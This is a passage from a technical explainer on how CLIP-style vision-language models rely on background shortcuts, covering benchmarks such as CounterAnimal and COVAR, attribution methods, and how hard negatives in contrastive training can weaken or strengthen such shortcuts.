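The Arctic fox and the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, are exceptions. Both appeared slightly more often on grass than on snow, yet the model used to choose the photographs was far better at recognizing them on snow. Both animals are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the animals probably look different in the two settings, as well as the backgrounds.

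### Are ImageNet-trained models more robust?

Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These lost less accuracy on the hard set than CLIP did, even though CLIP had done better on earlier robustness tests. But researchers had mostly designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, whereas CounterAnimal uses the weaknesses of a CLIP model.

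To see how much the choice of model matters, Wang and colleagues built a second version, CounterAnimal-I, the same way, but from the errors of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the easy to the hard set, in percentage points. The CLIP models are OpenAI's.

| Architecture | CounterAnimal: CLIP | CounterAnimal: ImageNet-trained | CounterAnimal-I: CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: ImageNet-trained |
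|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 | 15 | 18 | 28 |
| ResNet-101 | 19 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| ViT-B/32 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17 | 10 | 17 | 18 |

CLIP does worse in every row on CounterAnimal and better in every row on CounterAnimal-I. The results changed most for the two models used to choose the photographs. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, used to choose CounterAnimal-I, lost 28 points on that set and 15 on CounterAnimal. The LAION-400M CLIP model, used to choose CounterAnimal, lost 30 points on that set and 20 on CounterAnimal-I.

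Some of this is because the two kinds of model have learned different correlations. Some of it is probably chance, since with a limited number of photographs, a background can turn out worst for one model partly through bad luck. The prompt matters too. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with the average of OpenAI's 80 templates, the LAION-400M model's drop shrank from 30 points to 23. They concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted the prompt.

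ImageNet-trained models also have an advantage in overall accuracy, because they trained on the exact labels in this test. Comparing models with equal accuracy on the easy set removes some of the difference between them. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 73.1% on the easy set to 56.6% on the hard set, and VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, fell from 73.4% to 56.1%. In other pairs, the ImageNet-trained model still drops less. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 85% to 70%, while an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 fell from 85% to 75%. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has its own background-related weaknesses, but weak evidence that CLIP is generally less robust than other models.

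### Which part of the image drives an error?

Agarwal and colleagues doubted that backgrounds explain most of the drop. Flamingos, for instance, stand in water in the easy set but appear against the sky in the hard set, where their pose is different. They investigated this with the region-hiding method behind the water ouzel and water snake examples, which they call Cluster-based Concept Importance. It works like this:

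1. The image encoder turns every patch of the picture into a vector. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, in a 14 × 14 grid.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups patches with similar vectors. One cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
3. The program hides one cluster at a time. Patches in a transformer pass on information through attention, which gives each patch a weight, and the program sets the weights of the hidden patches to zero in every layer. This leaves the pixels alone, so there is no black rectangle in the image that could confuse the model.
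4. The program measures how far the similarity between the image and the caption falls without that cluster.

If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster $k$ hidden, the importance of the cluster is its share of the total drop:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

To test whether these scores identify the pixels that matter, Agarwal and colleagues gradually replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster with these scores than with those from any earlier method they compared.

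They then applied the method to the wrong answers that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gave on CounterAnimal. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each photograph, and classified each error as background-driven or foreground-driven based on how the important regions overlapped with the outlines. For the foreground-driven errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted animal and the real one look alike.

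CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors accounted for 6.23% on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set, while confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, accounted for 60.4%. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% is higher than either error rate. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, so by this count they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates.

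### Replacing the background

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR (Controlled Variants), a test that changes the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as zebras and dishwashers, and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a railway track and a living room. This gave 33,000 images.

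The accuracy of ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points lower on average than on the original photographs. The drop varied widely by class, from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Most, but not all, of the classes that were sensitive with this model were also sensitive with others. For example, accuracy on barn spiders dropped by about 20% with ViT-B/16 and about 80% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

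The rest of COVAR's 396,000 images add other changes to these new backgrounds, such as rotation or a different viewpoint. Making the object smaller within a larger scene increased reliance on the background the most. It cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 52% to 25% and raised the background-driven share of its errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. In one picture, CLIP recognized an elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight car when the elephant was made smaller. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26%, but hardly changed the share of background-driven errors.

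### How can both results be right?

COVAR suggests that the background matters a lot, while the error counts from CounterAnimal suggest that it matters little. One reason for the difference is that a model can make a mistake because a helpful background is missing, and the masking method would not attribute that mistake to the background.

Suppose that in a photograph of a polar bear on snow, the bear adds 0.20 to the similarity with "polar bear" and the snow adds 0.04. For "Arctic fox", the bear adds 0.21 and the snow adds 0.02, so the model correctly picks "polar bear" by 0.24 to 0.23. If the bear is on grass and the grass adds nothing to either score, the model wrongly picks "Arctic fox" by 0.21 to 0.20. Because all of the winning score comes from the bear, the masking method would classify this error as a foreground-driven confusion between similar animals, even though the model would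 have been right if the bear had been on snow.

The COVAR results suggest that this happens often. Replacing the backgrounds lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by almost 24 points, but the masking method classified only 15.6% of its errors on the new images as background-driven. Those errors occurred on 7.5% of all the images, so they account for less than a third of the lost accuracy, even though only the background was supposed to change. Some of the remaining loss may come from editing mistakes that damaged the object. The rest would be cases like the polar bear, in which the background no longer helped the model choose between similar classes.

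The background may therefore still influence CLIP strongly, even though few of its errors on CounterAnimal come from naming an animal based on the wrong background alone, as in the "water snake" example. The share of such errors doesn't measure how often CLIP needs the right background to give the right answer.

### Cutting the animal out

Removing the background from both sets is a more direct way to measure how much of the gap comes from it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to separate the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph. They replaced everything outside the chosen object with plain grey, cropped the image around the object and gave the result to CLIP.

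Removing the background reduced the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 15.0 points to 8.5. The hard photographs were still harder without a background, and Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that other differences between the sets may account for most of the gap. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input and leaves the background visible. Its gap fell only slightly, from 17.0 points to 15.2.

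The grey background did not help some models. The gap stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, two datasets strictly filtered for quality. For these models, CounterAnimal may mostly measure how hard the animals are to recognize.

Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the objects in a photograph, then chose the one for which CLIP's probability for the correct answer was highest. Because this choice requires knowing the answer, the method can diagnose the model but isn't a usable classifier. However, choosing the object without knowing the answer gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which is a bigger problem because COVAR suggests that size matters a great deal. If the animals in the hard set tend to be smaller, some of the 6.5-point improvement comes from enlarging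 them.

The same procedure worked much better on the composite images of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when CLIP chose among species names, which were then sorted into landbirds and waterbirds.

### Tracing cues inside the embedding

The methods described so far look for regions of the image, but some cues, such as an overall colour, have no clear location. *From What to How* looks for them in the embedding, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of components. The autoencoder had 30,000 components and could use 64 of them for any one image. The images that activate a component most strongly show what it represents, such as clip art or shades of red.

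The next step is to estimate how much each component contributes to CLIP's answer. If $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$ and $y$ is the similarity between the image and the text, then

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

is roughly how far the similarity would fall if the component were set to zero. The method flags a component when this number is more than three standard deviations above its usual value for the class. On ImageNet, this led to more than 220 failure cases of four types: spurious visual cues, ambiguous words, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the picture. Background shortcuts are therefore only one of several ways in which CLIP matches an image with the wrong text.

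The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from a linear classifier trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Analysis suggested that the classifier treated a red tint as a sign that there was no melanoma. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

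They then retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of the red component to the embeddings, which made red useless as a cue. When they added red to the images again, performance on melanomas fell by only about 5 points instead of 21. This is stronger evidence than a map of important regions because they changed the suspected cue and saw the answers change.

### Model size and training data

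Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data have smaller gaps on CounterAnimal. The last column of this table is the error rate on the hard set divided by the error rate on the easy set, calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
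| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

With the same training data, replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-bigG/14 cut the drop by more than half. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced it by less than 2 points for ViT-L/14. Training on DataComp-1B, which has about half as many pairs as LAION-2B but stricter filtering, reduced it much more. This fits the theory that CLIP learns whatever correlations its data contains, since more data of the same kind contains the same correlations.

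However, every model in the table makes about twice as many errors on the hard set as on the easy set. Larger models and better data make CLIP more accurate on both sets, and the gap in points shrinks along with the errors. CLIP therefore becomes less dependent on the background if dependence is measured by the gap in points, but hardly changes if it is measured by the ratio of errors. Wang and colleagues also compared models relative to the general trend between easy and hard accuracy, and still found that model size and data quality helped more than the amount of data.

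The generative models tested, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, had accuracy drops of only 8 and 10 points when choosing among 20 classes. But they classified fewer than half of even the easy photographs correctly, so the small drops are not a sign of robustness.

### SigLIP 2 and other newer encoders

Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 contrastive models on COVAR, including versions of SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP. The table shows some of their results on the images with new backgrounds. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

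| Model | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, 256 pixels | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
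| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, 256 pixels | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14, 224 pixels | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

Two of the three SigLIP 2 versions tested here are more accurate than the original SigLIP, but none makes fewer background-driven errors, in which the background suggests the wrong answer. The best model, a large CLIP trained on the filtered DFN-5B data, has a background-driven error rate only 2 percentage points of all images lower than that of OpenAI's much smaller ViT-B/16. Newer encoders are therefore better at recognizing objects on strange backgrounds, but they don't make many fewer background-driven errors.

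In the DataComp-1B models, the background-driven share falls from 23.6% with 32-pixel patches to 14.2% with 16-pixel patches. OpenAI's two models show no such benefit, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background.

How a model combines its patches may also matter. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) replaced CLIP's summary vector with the maximum over all patches and started training from encoders pretrained on images or text alone. The average overlap between the model's object regions and human-drawn outlines rose from 17.5% to 50.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The new model was also more robust on Waterbirds, which suggests that a model is less likely to confuse an object with its background if it represents where the object is.

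### What does an accuracy gap show?

A performance gap between two sets of photographs shows that a model is less reliable on one of them, but not why. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to test for background bias. *SwordBench* (2026) uses it to evaluate methods for removing that bias, and Zaazou and Thomas turn it into pairs of similar animals. In one of their tasks, a classifier must distinguish ptarmigans from prairie chickens. Each bird appears on only one background in training, and most of the test images reverse the pairing. A model that relies on snow will fail this test, but a model that has learned that ptarmigans are white might fail it too.

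A model can also rely on a shortcut without showing a gap. It may get part of its score from the snow and still recognize the bear without it, unless the bear is far away or half hidden. But a correlation in the data doesn't always become a shortcut. For example, CLIP did not learn the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

The most informative comparisons keep the object the same and change only the background. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) does this with 23,176 composite images of birds, using encoders from OpenAI, LAION and SigLIP. It moves birds between types of background, such as from water to land, and adds a control that COVAR lacks, in which the new background is of the same type as the old one. It then measures how each change affects the margin, which is the lead of the class that the model originally predicted.

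Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. In one set of prompts and images, replacing water with land changed the margin 1.67 times as much as the control, which replaced one water scene with another, for OpenAI's encoder, 1.56 times as much for LAION's and 1.39 times as much for SigLIP's. The control therefore had 60% to 72% of the effect of replacing water with land, so much of what looks like a learned link between waterbirds and water could be sensitivity to any change of scene, or to the visible edges of a pasted bird.

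## What is a hard negative, and when does it remove a shortcut?

A hard negative is a mismatched image or caption that the model scores almost as high as the true match. For a photograph of a gull on a lake, a caption about a duck on a lake and a caption about a gull in a car park are both likely to be hard negatives. The model has to recognize the bird to reject the duck caption, but it only has to recognize the lake to reject the car park caption, so training on the car park caption strengthens the shortcut. A hard negative removes a shortcut only if it shares the spurious feature with the true match and differs in the core feature.

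### Why near matches dominate training

Differentiating the InfoNCE loss shows how strongly each wrong caption pushes on the model. For image $i$, the half of the loss that compares the image with captions is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}=-\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}+\log\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of image $i$ with caption $k$. The similarity with a wrong caption $j$ appears only in the sum on the right, so differentiating gives

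$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}=\frac{P_{ij}}{\tau}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $j$. For the true caption, the derivative is $-(1-P_{ii})/\tau$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) points out that this pull toward the true caption equals the combined push away from the wrong captions.

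The push from a wrong caption $j$ is $e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ik})/\tau}$ times the push from another wrong caption $k$. For the duck and kitchen captions, which have similarities of 0.28 and 0.10, this ratio is 13 at a temperature of 0.07 and about 66 million at 0.01.

A batch contains many easy negatives, and their small gradients add up. In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with a hard negative made for every pair. With a batch size of 1,024, the easy negatives still accounted for at least 72% of the gradient. Smaller batches gave the hard negatives a larger share but made the model worse overall. They instead added a margin $m$ to the hard negative's score inside the softmax, which multiplies its odds by $e^m$. The largest margin they used, 2, multiplies the odds by about 7.

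Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Negatives Matter?*, found a different problem when they fine-tuned a version of CLIP on long, detailed captions in batches of 128. The model separated the easy negatives so quickly that the loss fell below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured in the first pass through the data. The gradient was numerically zero in 47% of measurements over the whole run, but the model still confused nearly identical captions.

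One remedy raises each wrong caption's score by half its similarity to the right caption, so the true match has to outscore a near-duplicate by a wider margin. This was combined with a loss that matches single words to image patches. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with captions averaging 123 words, the top search result was correct 88.3% of the time in one direction and 86.2% in the other. The best earlier method reached 84.7% and 82.6%.

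Both margins strengthen hard negatives that are already in the batch, regardless of whether a negative shares the background or the object. They would therefore strengthen the car park caption as readily as the duck caption.

### The gull example with hard negatives

Take again the batch of four captions at a temperature of 0.2, in which a gull on a lake competes with a kettle in a kitchen, a dog in a park and a truck on a road. A model that uses only the object and a model that uses only the background both have a loss of about 0.020 on the gull image. Now replace the truck caption with "a duck on a lake". The background-only model gives this caption a similarity of 1, the same as the true caption, so its loss becomes

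$$-\ln\frac{e^5}{2e^5+2}=\ln(2+2e^{-5})\approx 0.700$$

The object-only model still gives all three wrong captions a similarity of 0, and its loss stays at 0.020. If the new caption is "a gull in a car park" instead, the two results are swapped.

| Wrong captions in the batch | Loss using only the object | Loss using only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Three random captions | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Duck on a lake, two random | 0.020 | 0.700 |
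| Gull in a car park, two random | 0.700 | 0.020 |
| Duck on a lake, gull in a car park, one random | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The duck caption also restores the training signal that the shortcut had removed. The background-only model gives the gull and duck captions each a probability of about 50%, so the total push from the wrong captions is 25 times as strong as with three random ones.

A real model can use both features. Suppose that it gives weight $w$ to the object and $1-w$ to the background, so the duck caption has a similarity of $1-w$. With three random captions, the loss is the same for every $w$. With the duck caption, it is

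$$\ln(1+e^{-5w}+2e^{-5})$$

which falls steadily as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. Training then moves the model from the lake to the bird.

With both the duck caption and the car park caption in the batch, the loss is lowest at $w=1/2$, where it is about 0.158. With $a$ captions like the duck one and $b$ like the car park one, the loss is lowest at $w=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{10}\ln(a/b)$, as long as this is between 0 and 1. Three duck captions for every car park caption would raise $w$ only to 0.61. A model for searching photographs needs both features, but in a model for identifying birds, even a minority of negatives like the car park caption keeps some weight on the background.

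### The condition for removing a shortcut

If a negative has the same spurious feature as the true match, that feature raises both scores equally and can't distinguish the two. If the negative also differs from the match in its core feature, the model can reduce the loss by using the core feature. A negative must meet both conditions to remove the shortcut, and random negatives usually don't share the spurious feature.

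The same condition applies when the negatives are images. For the caption "a photo of a waterbird" and a true image of a gull on a lake, a woodpecker on a lake is a suitable negative, while a kettle would be too easy to reject. The caption doesn't always have to name the background, because a model that links ducks with water may give "a duck" a high score for any picture of a lake.

Researchers have used the same principle to remove other kinds of information. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) describes methods that draw all the pairs for a comparison from examples with the same value of a chosen variable, such as pictures with a blue sky. The model then can't use the sky to identify the right match. *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) applies this to tables of personal data, holding age constant in a dataset about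 credit approval and gender constant in one about income. It reports that the ordinary InfoNCE loss doesn't remove the effect of these attributes.

Robinson and colleagues proved in 2021 that holding a feature constant in every comparison can remove it completely from the learned representation. To remove a shortcut this way, someone first has to decide which feature is spurious.

### Choosing negatives by similarity

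Most methods don't know which features are spurious, so they select negatives by how similar the model finds them. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, gave a widely used rule for this. If $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ its embedding and $p$ the distribution of the training data, they draw negatives $x^-$ from

$$q_\beta(x^-)\propto e^{\beta f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

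The parameter $\beta\geq 0$ sets how hard the negatives are. At $\beta=0$ the sampling is random, and as $\beta$ grows, it concentrates on the images closest to $x$.

For a model that relies on the background, the closest images to a gull on a lake are other pictures of lakes, many of which show different objects. Choosing the closest images as negatives therefore tends to expose the model's current shortcut. Once the model relies on the bird instead, the closest images include gulls in other places, and training against these pushes it back towards relying on the background. At every stage, the closest images also include other gulls on lakes. Training treats these false negatives as mismatches even though they fit.

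False negatives are harmful because neither the object nor the background can separate them from the true match. If the gull batch contains a second caption about a gull on a lake, the object-only model and the background-only model both have a loss of 0.700. A model can reduce this loss only by finding an irrelevant difference between the two captions.

Robinson and colleagues correct for this with an estimate of how common false negatives are. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a random image has the same class as $x$. The distribution $q_\beta$ is then a mixture of true negatives $q_\beta^-$ and false negatives $q_\beta^+$:

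$$q_\beta=(1-\pi)\,q_\beta^-+\pi\,q_\beta^+\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_\beta^-=\frac{q_\beta-\pi\,q_\beta^+}{1-\pi}$$

Nobody has to identify individual false negatives. The method estimates their average contribution from altered copies of $x$, which certainly have the same class, and subtracts it. If $s=f(x)^\top f(x^-)$ and $s^+$ is the score of the matching pair, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\frac{Q}{1-\pi}\left(\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[e^{s}]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta^+}[e^{s}]\right)}$$

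where $Q$ is usually the number of negatives. The program doesn't need to build special batches either. It draws ordinary ones and multiplies each negative's term by $e^{\beta s}$, divided by the average of $e^{\beta s}$ over the batch. This technique, called importance sampling, takes two extra lines of code.

Robinson and colleagues tested the method on images without captions. Compared with SimCLR, a standard method, it raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR100, two sets of small photographs. On CIFAR10, the gain was slight and disappeared with more negatives. On tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%, while correcting for false negatives alone raised it only to 53.7%.

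Harder negatives did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off when Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the matching images, which also made the correction more accurate. Without labels, a large $\beta$ could reduce accuracy, probably because too many of the hardest negatives were false negatives.

With the hardest possible true negatives, the best embedding provably puts all images of a class at one point and spreads the classes as far apart as possible. A photo of a gull on a lake would then have the same embedding as a photo of a gull in a car park. But the proof assumes that any two images of the same class can be a matching pair. Without labels, a matching pair is two copies of one photograph, so the model can still use the lake to match them.

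### Weighting negatives in image-caption training

Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, adapted this rule to captions in a model called DiHT. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\alpha\,e^{s_{ii}/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(N-1)\,e^{\beta s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\beta s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

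The loss also includes a corresponding term for each caption. The weights $w_{ij}$ average 1, and a larger $\beta$ shifts more weight to the hardest negatives. To allow for false negatives, $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the true pair's term. Robinson and colleagues applied a correction of the same form, subtracting an estimate based on one matching example. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary loss.

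In the gull example, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, the duck caption gets a weight of 2.96 out of a total of 3 when the model uses only the background. That model's loss rises from 0.700 to 1.376, while the object-only model's stays at 0.020. But if all three wrong captions are random, they get equal weights and the losses don't change, so weighting helps only if the batch already contains a hard negative.

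Radenovic and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on 438 million pairs from LAION, with and without the hard-negative weights. With the weights, the model ranked a correct caption first for 62.0% of COCO images, up from 60.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 72.0%. When they trained on a cleaner dataset of 63 million pairs, the weights helped more, raising the COCO score from 59.9% to 65.5% and ImageNet accuracy from 65.5% to 67.8%. These tests measure general performance, so the gains could come from finer distinctions of any kind, not only from relying less on backgrounds.

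### Where do hard negatives come from?

The source of a hard negative determines what it can share with the true match, and therefore which shortcuts it can break.

| Source | Example for a gull on a lake | Shortcuts it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Mining the training data | A real photograph of a duck on a lake | Backgrounds that also appear with other objects |
| Editing the caption | "A duck on a lake" | Cues that the caption names or strongly suggests |
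| Generating an image from the edited caption | A new picture of a duck on a different lake | Cues that the caption describes |
| Editing the image | The same photograph with the gull changed into a duck | Any cue that the edit leaves unchanged, even if no caption mentions it |
| Combining embeddings | An average of "a duck on a lake" and "a swan on a lake" | Cues that captions in the batch already share |

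Mining means searching the data for similar items and putting them in the same batch. It works well for gulls, because pictures of ducks on lakes are common, but less well when the correlation is strong. In Waterbirds, only 5% of landbirds appear on water, and the harsher version of the dataset has none, which leaves nothing to mine. Mining by similarity also collects false negatives, which methods such as Correct-N-Contrast avoid by using class labels.

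Text in the image is another cue that is hard to handle by mining. Radenovic and colleagues found that up to about 30% of the LAION images they inspected contained part of the caption as text. A suitable negative would show the same words over a different scene, and such images are presumably rare. Radenovic and colleagues instead removed the images with caption text, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 58.7% to 61.5%.

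### Editing captions

Changing part of a caption is easy and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. NegCLIP, an early method, swaps words using simple rules, and later methods use a language model to rewrite the caption.

What the model learns depends on which word in the caption is changed. Changing "gull" to "duck" in "a gull on a lake" creates a negative that can weaken the background shortcut, while changing "lake" to "beach" creates one that strengthens it. Swapping the two nouns to get "a lake on a gull" works against a different shortcut, in which the model recognizes the words but ignores their order.

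Im and colleagues choose which caption words to change by concreteness, which is how strongly people associate a word with something they can perceive. Their program, ConcretePlant, looks up each caption's words in a table of human ratings and samples from the most concrete ones. A language model then changes the chosen word, and an image generator changes the picture to match. Changing an abstract word might produce a picture that looks almost the same as the old one and still fits the original caption.

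Im and colleagues compared pictures made by changing concrete words with pictures made by changing abstract ones. The concrete negatives were easier. An independent contrastive model chose the right caption for 92% of the images in the concrete set and 84% in the abstract set, and the right image for 51% and 40% of the captions. They still favour concrete negatives, because a visible difference gives the model something to learn from. Their model, trained on these negatives with the variable margin, had the best overall results of the models they compared on tests with slightly altered captions.

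ConcretePlant balances changes to objects, attributes and relations, which suits a model that has to interpret whole captions. To remove a background shortcut, it would also have to identify which word names the background. Concreteness doesn't distinguish "gull" from "lake", since both are concrete words.

Edited captions can also be false negatives. If a photograph shows both a gull and a duck but the caption mentions only the gull, the edited caption "a duck on a lake" is still true. *FineGen* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog", which may describe the same picture equally well. A language model given only the caption can't detect this.

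FineGen therefore checks each new caption against the image in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the image and then changes details of the description, such as a colour.
2. The model, now in the role of a verifier, checks that the changed caption is false for this image but could be true of some other image. It rejects "furry car", for example, because no real car fits the description.
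3. If the caption fails, the verifier's explanation goes to a corrector, which rewrites the caption and sends it back for another check.

Kong and colleagues used this process to write 99,970 wrong captions for 9,997 ImageNet photographs, at a cost of about $100. People checked 11,423 descriptions and phrases from the dataset, including ones meant to be correct, and found errors in 3.3%. The process used one commercial model, so the verifier may miss the same kinds of errors that the generator makes.

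They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on these captions. On the hardest part of the FG-OVD test, where the wrong descriptions differ from the right one only in small details, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 34.5%. On the easiest part, where the wrong descriptions are unrelated, it rose only from 75.8% to 76.1%. These results are consistent with the new negatives mainly teaching fine distinctions, but the fine-tuning also used a special training method, so they don't isolate the effect of checking the captions.

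About two thirds of the edits changed a colour, and most of the rest changed a material. These edits keep the background and the type of object the same. If a photo shows a grey gull at a lake, a model can't reject the caption "a white gull" by looking at the lake. It has to look at the bird, but it doesn't have to learn what makes the bird a gull.

### Generating and editing images

In *TripletCLIP*, Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024) used the language model Mistral-7B to change a few details of each caption, then used the image generator SDXL-Turbo to make an image matching the edited caption. This produced 13 million image-caption pairs in which the caption is wrong for the original image but right for the generated one.

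The loss has two parts. The first trains the model to match each real image to its own caption rather than the edited one. The second trains it to match each generated image to the edited caption rather than the original. Neither part directly compares the real image with the generated one. The generated image mainly shows the model what the edited caption describes.

Patel and colleagues tested the parts separately on small models trained from scratch. In the SugarCrepe test, included in the table below, the model chooses between a correct caption and a slightly altered one.

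| Hard negatives | SugarCrepe | Image and caption retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Images only | 56.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| Captions only | 61.7% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Both (TripletCLIP) | 63.5% | 16.4% | 7.3% |

Edited captions alone helped the model choose between similar captions but barely improved its ImageNet score. Using both edited captions and images that match them nearly doubled the retrieval and ImageNet scores. Part of this gain may come from having twice as many matching image-caption pairs to learn from.

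SDXL-Turbo draws each picture from the caption alone, so the new picture shows a different lake, perhaps with different light and a different shore. The two pictures share only what the caption mentions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CounterAnimal, try to avoid this in *VITRIX-CLIPIN* by using edited photographs. Their method, CLIP-IN, uses UltraEdit, a dataset of about 4 million examples built to train image editors. Each example has an original image, an editing instruction, the edited image and a caption for each version.

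Each image is a hard negative for the other image's caption. Unlike TripletCLIP, CLIP-IN also works in the opposite direction, so each caption has to match its own image and not the other version. Because most of the scene stays the same, the model can't use the light, the shore or anything else outside the edit to tell the two images apart. This makes image editing the most direct way to satisfy the condition for an unmentioned background. But an instruction such as "move the gull to a beach" would create a negative that rewards the shortcut, and CLIP-IN doesn't select instructions to avoid such negatives.

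Wang and colleagues compared the two sources by fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on 1.4 million examples of each. The average retrieval score rose from 60.7% to 72.9% with UltraEdit and to 70.6% with TripletCLIP's data. ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower with UltraEdit (75.8% versus 76.3%). Most of the retrieval improvement occurred with both sources, so it can't be due to the choice of hard negatives. In a separate test at higher resolution, the score was 71.0% after training on long captions without edited images, and 73.1% when the edited images were added.

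They also used the new image encoders in LLaVA-1.5. MMVP tests generative models on pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly but people can easily tell apart. LLaVA's MMVP score fell from 24.7% to 22.1% with the encoder trained on edited images but not long captions, although this version did better on several general tests. With the encoder trained on both, the score rose to 28.0%. Hard negatives that improve retrieval therefore don't guarantee better vision in a larger system that uses the same encoder.

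### SNAP and synthetic embeddings

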